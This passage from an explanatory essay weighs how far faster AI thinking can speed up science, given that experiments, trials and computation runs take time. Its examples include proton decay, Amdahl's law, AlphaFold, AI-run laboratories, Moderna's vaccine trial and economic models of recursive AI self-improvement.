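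In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed another elegant theory that later failed its test, in which three of the four fundamental forces are aspects of a single force. The theory agreed with what physicists already knew, and it implied that protons eventually decay, after an average of perhaps 10³¹ years or less. Physicists could test this by watching a great many protons at once. A detector in a salt mine in Ohio monitored 3,300 tonnes of water, which contains about 10³³ protons, so about 100 should have decayed each year if the average lifetime was 10³¹ years. By 1983 the detector had recorded none of the expected decays, and physicists gave up the simplest version of the theory.

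Someone in 1980 who judged the theory only by its logic and its fit with existing data would have had good reason to believe it. The experiment also shows that a slow natural process does not always limit the pace of research, since the large tank made the long wait unnecessary.

### How many experiments a question needs

Suppose one of 1,024 wells contains a poison, and each well is equally likely to be the one. A test shows whether a water sample contains the poison. Because the test has only two possible results, it provides at most 1 bit of information. Identifying the well takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so no method can do it in fewer than ten tests on average. *That Alien Message* states the same limit by saying that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

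| Method | Tests needed on average |
|---|---|
| Test one well at a time | About 512 |
| Mix samples from half the remaining wells and test the mixture | 10 |
| Use a test that provides only 0.1 bits | At least 100 |

Testing one well at a time is wasteful because the result is nearly certain in advance, so the first test provides only about 0.011 bits. Mixing the samples makes both results equally likely, which gives the full bit. In the last row, the test gives the wrong answer about 32 per cent of the time, so it provides roughly 0.1 bits even when the samples are mixed this way.

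A chemist who thinks of mixing samples therefore saves about 500 tests, but she can't reduce the remaining ten by thinking further about the same wells. To do better, she needs other information. If an old map shows that only 32 of the wells lie downstream of a disused tannery, and she knows the poison came from there, five tests are enough. A better instrument can also help, because a measurement that distinguishes 1,000 levels can provide almost 10 bits at once.

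Scientific questions are rarely this tidy. The true hypothesis may be missing from the list, and there may be no experiment that divides the list in half. Nobody knows how close ordinary research comes to the limit. If research is more like testing wells one at a time, a more intelligent experimenter could save a lot of work but would still need experiments.

### How much faster research could go

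The number of experiments matters less to a forecaster than the time they take. If a fraction f of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can hurry, and everything else becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1/[f + (1 − f)/s]

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, says that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If experiments take 30 per cent of a project's time and thinking takes the rest, thinking ten times faster makes the project 2.7 times faster. Thinking a hundred times faster makes it 3.26 times faster, and infinitely fast thinking would make it only 3.33 times faster.

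That limit applies only if the experiments stay the same. A ten-year project might consist of seven years of thinking and six consecutive six-month experiments. The table shows what happens if the thinking takes no time and the experiments change too.

| Change to the experiments | Time they take | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 3.3 |
| Better choices make three of the six unnecessary | 1.5 years | 6.7 |
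| A reliable simulation replaces four of the six | 1 year | 10 |
| The team runs them in two rounds of three | 1 year | 10 |
| The team runs all six at once | 6 months | 20 |

Experiments can be run at the same time without wasting any of them. The chemist can number her wells from 0 to 1,023 in binary, using ten digits for each. Her first mixture contains water from every well whose first digit is 1, her second from every well whose second digit is 1, and so on. She can test all ten mixtures on the same day, and the results give her the ten digits of the poisoned well's number.

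She can do this because she knows all ten questions in advance. A doctor looking for a safe dose has to see how patients respond to a low dose before trying a higher one. Simulating a poorly understood organ saves little time, because scientists don't yet know what to put in the simulation.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, applies similar reasoning to whole fields of science. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work 10 to 100 times faster than people. He lists five things that would still hold them back:

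- the speed of the outside world, because cells and animals take time to grow;
- a lack of data, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories and too few collider results to choose between them;
- complexity, since some systems are chaotic;
- human constraints, such as laws on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits;
- physical laws, such as the speed of light.

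Amodei expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around some of these limits over time, for instance by developing tests on cells that replace slower tests on animals. He guesses that AI could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He doubts that it could produce 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

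By Amdahl's law, research can speed up tenfold only if the experiments that nobody can shorten, avoid or run in parallel take up no more than a tenth of current research time. Amodei is optimistic because he thinks a few discoveries, mostly new tools and techniques, drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, and often later than they could have been made. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

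The lack of an idea explains only part of the 25-year CRISPR delay, because researchers also had to find out what CRISPR does, partly by exposing bacteria used in yogurt to viruses. On Kelly's view, even a tenfold speed-up would be hard to achieve for something like ageing, where results take so long to appear. Other readers found Amodei too cautious. They saw no reason to be confident that his limits would hold for systems far beyond human ability, running in much greater numbers. Nobody has measured how much research time is irreducible, so the tenfold figure is a guess by Amodei, an experienced biologist whose company sells AI.

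### Predicting the shapes of proteins

Both essays from 2008 mention protein folding. As an example of thinkism, Kelly quotes a scenario in which an AI solves it within hours. In Yudkowsky's story, people take about a century to solve the aliens' version. Both can now be compared with a real case.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it can do. Measuring one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted many proteins' shapes from their amino acid sequences about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

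AlphaFold could do this because its training data included about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured and shared since the 1970s. Its predictions outnumber those measurements by more than a thousand to one. It also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together, they probably touch when the chain folds. When few relatives are known, the predictions are usually worse. The laws of physics should determine how a chain folds, but people who had tried for decades to calculate this mainly from those laws had much less success.

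Biologists still have to check AlphaFold's predictions. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared them with laboratory data and found large errors in about 10 per cent of the highest-confidence ones. They recommended treating predictions as hypotheses. AlphaFold counts against Kelly's claim that computation couldn't quickly solve such a problem, but AlphaFold would have been impossible without half a century of experiments.

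Designing a new protein is a further step, because the design has to work in a test tube. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes an attempt to make proteins that stick to 15 chosen targets, with little human involvement after the first instructions. More than 20 per cent of the designs by two of the company's models worked. At 20 per cent, a laboratory needs to test five designs on average to find one that works. Older methods often succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time, so they required far more tests. Laboratories still have to test the new designs, because the success rate varied from 90 per cent for one target to zero for another.

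### AI systems that run experiments

Amodei expects AI to design experiments and carry them out through robots or human assistants, which some early systems already do. He says critics are wrong to picture AI only as a tool for analysing data that people have collected.

In May 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse described Robin, a group of AI agents that proposed treating a common cause of blindness in old age with ripasudil, a glaucoma drug. Robin chose the experiments and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. The drug had a promising effect on eye cells, but that doesn't show it would help patients.

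In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find cheaper ways to make a protein in a mixture of chemicals instead of in living cells. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the companies reported that the cost fell by about 40 per cent from the previous best. Thousands of tests could run at once, but GPT-5 could plan each round only after it had the results of the one before. The problem also suited automation, because the robots could measure success directly and the chemistry was fast.

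Anthropic's own biology laboratory made a more ambitious claim in September 2026. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported that Claude had found a previously uncharacterised system with only high-level direction from scientists. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe the work in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

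In 21 hours, about 950 agents collected more than 200,000 possible enzymes, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20. One agent found that, in viruses that infect bacteria, the DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme contained a sequence that repeated at regular intervals. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

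Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that the researchers next looked at data another team had published in 2022 and found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules during an infection. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and again detected small RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses the RNA or that the system can edit genes.

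Each step needed a different kind of evidence. The repeats were already in the database, so finding them took only computation. The old infection data contained evidence of something its collectors had not been looking for. But the *E. coli* result had not been observed before, and the system's purpose still has not been, so the 950 agents could not have settled either by reading for another 21 hours.

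The discovery's originality is disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, an expert at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had shared its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. Scripps News reports that he had used Claude extensively for his doctorate and told CNN the two findings were essentially the same. Anthropic denies that its discovery came from his work. If he is right about the match, his team already knew of the system, but the agents could still have found it independently. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether they did.

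### Waiting for patients

Designing a new treatment sometimes takes only a small part of the time needed to develop it. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. The United States authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Designing it instantly would have saved two days out of about eleven months, although the quick design depended on years of earlier research.

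The main trial had about 30,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. The researchers then had to wait for some of them to catch the disease. In the final analysis, 185 people in the placebo group had fallen ill, compared with 11 in the vaccine group. At the same rate of infection, a trial with a tenth as many volunteers would have taken about ten times as long to see that many cases.

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. This fits a common rule of thumb that a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group to detect a difference between a drug and a placebo, where d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25. If AI designs more effective drugs, their trials can be smaller and easier to organise.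 Amodei thinks the COVID vaccines could have been ready in about two months.

But a smaller trial doesn't necessarily finish sooner. If a drug is supposed to prevent heart attacks over ten years, it takes years to show that even an excellent one works, unless doctors have an early sign that reliably predicts the later benefit. Amodei hopes for such signs in research on ageing. Showing that a sign is reliable also takes years of data, but researchers may be able to get that data from existing patient records and stored blood samples.

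Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease, illustrates the current pace. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose what the drug should act on and to design the molecule, and had a candidate in about 18 months. Results from a trial with 71 patients appeared around four years later, in 2025. They were encouraging, but each patient had taken the drug for only 12 weeks, and the company still had to run larger trials. Silver and Sutton concede that such delays could also slow the improvement of AI itself, to the extent that it depends on the physical world.

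### When the experiments are computations

AI research seems to avoid most of these delays because its experiments run on computers. To find out whether a new training method works, a researcher tries it on a model and measures the result. That result is derivable knowledge, since in principle it follows from the code, the data and the starting numbers, but nobody has a shortcut reliable enough to replace the training run. Small runs help predict large ones, but a method that works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one.

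*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI's contribution to this research would make progress speed up by itself, even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stayed the same. Its central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods made it about 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2.

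In their basic model, efficiency affects its own growth in two ways. Past discoveries can make the next one easier or harder to find. Greater efficiency also produces more capable models, which help to find further improvements. Progress speeds up by itself if

a + bc > 1

Here a is the percentage by which research speeds up when efficiency rises by 1 per cent and the models' capabilities stay the same. The second effect is bc, where c is the percentage by which capabilities rise when efficiency rises by 1 per cent, and b is the percentage by which research speeds up when capabilities rise by 1 per cent. With invented values of a = 0.4, b = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the total, a + bc, is 0.88, so each 1 per cent gain in efficiency speeds up research by less than 1 per cent, and growth slows. If b is 0.9 instead, the total is 1.12 and growth accelerates.

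A shortage of computing power for experiments could bring b back down, because better models would propose ideas faster than the available processors could test them. b could also fall if the research still needed human judgement at some stage, or if good training data ran short. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might become much better at finding more efficient algorithms without improving as much at other work. Rapid progress inside AI companies would then have less effect outside them.

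They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has actually added 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9 per cent compounds to a 2.4-fold gain and 15 per cent to a fourfold one. The 9 per cent figure relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which may be inaccurate, and the effect seems to be growing. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that there isn't overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, including experiments. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

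The start of self-sustaining AI improvement might be hard to recognise. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a measure, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, that compares how strongly AI improvements feed further improvement with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the measure is above 1, small improvements build on one another with each development cycle. AI research could pass that point before anyone noticed an acceleration, just as an epidemic can begin with a handful of cases. Progress could also be rapid below 1, for instance because companies were buying more processors.

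The length of each cycle also limits how fast capabilities can grow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that they can't grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless the time for each cycle shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the first cycle took six months, the second three, the third six weeks and so on, an unlimited number would fit into one year. If training and testing a new model always took at least a week, no more than 52 would fit. Even so, 52 cycles that each doubled a system's capabilities would multiply them by about 4.5 quadrillion.
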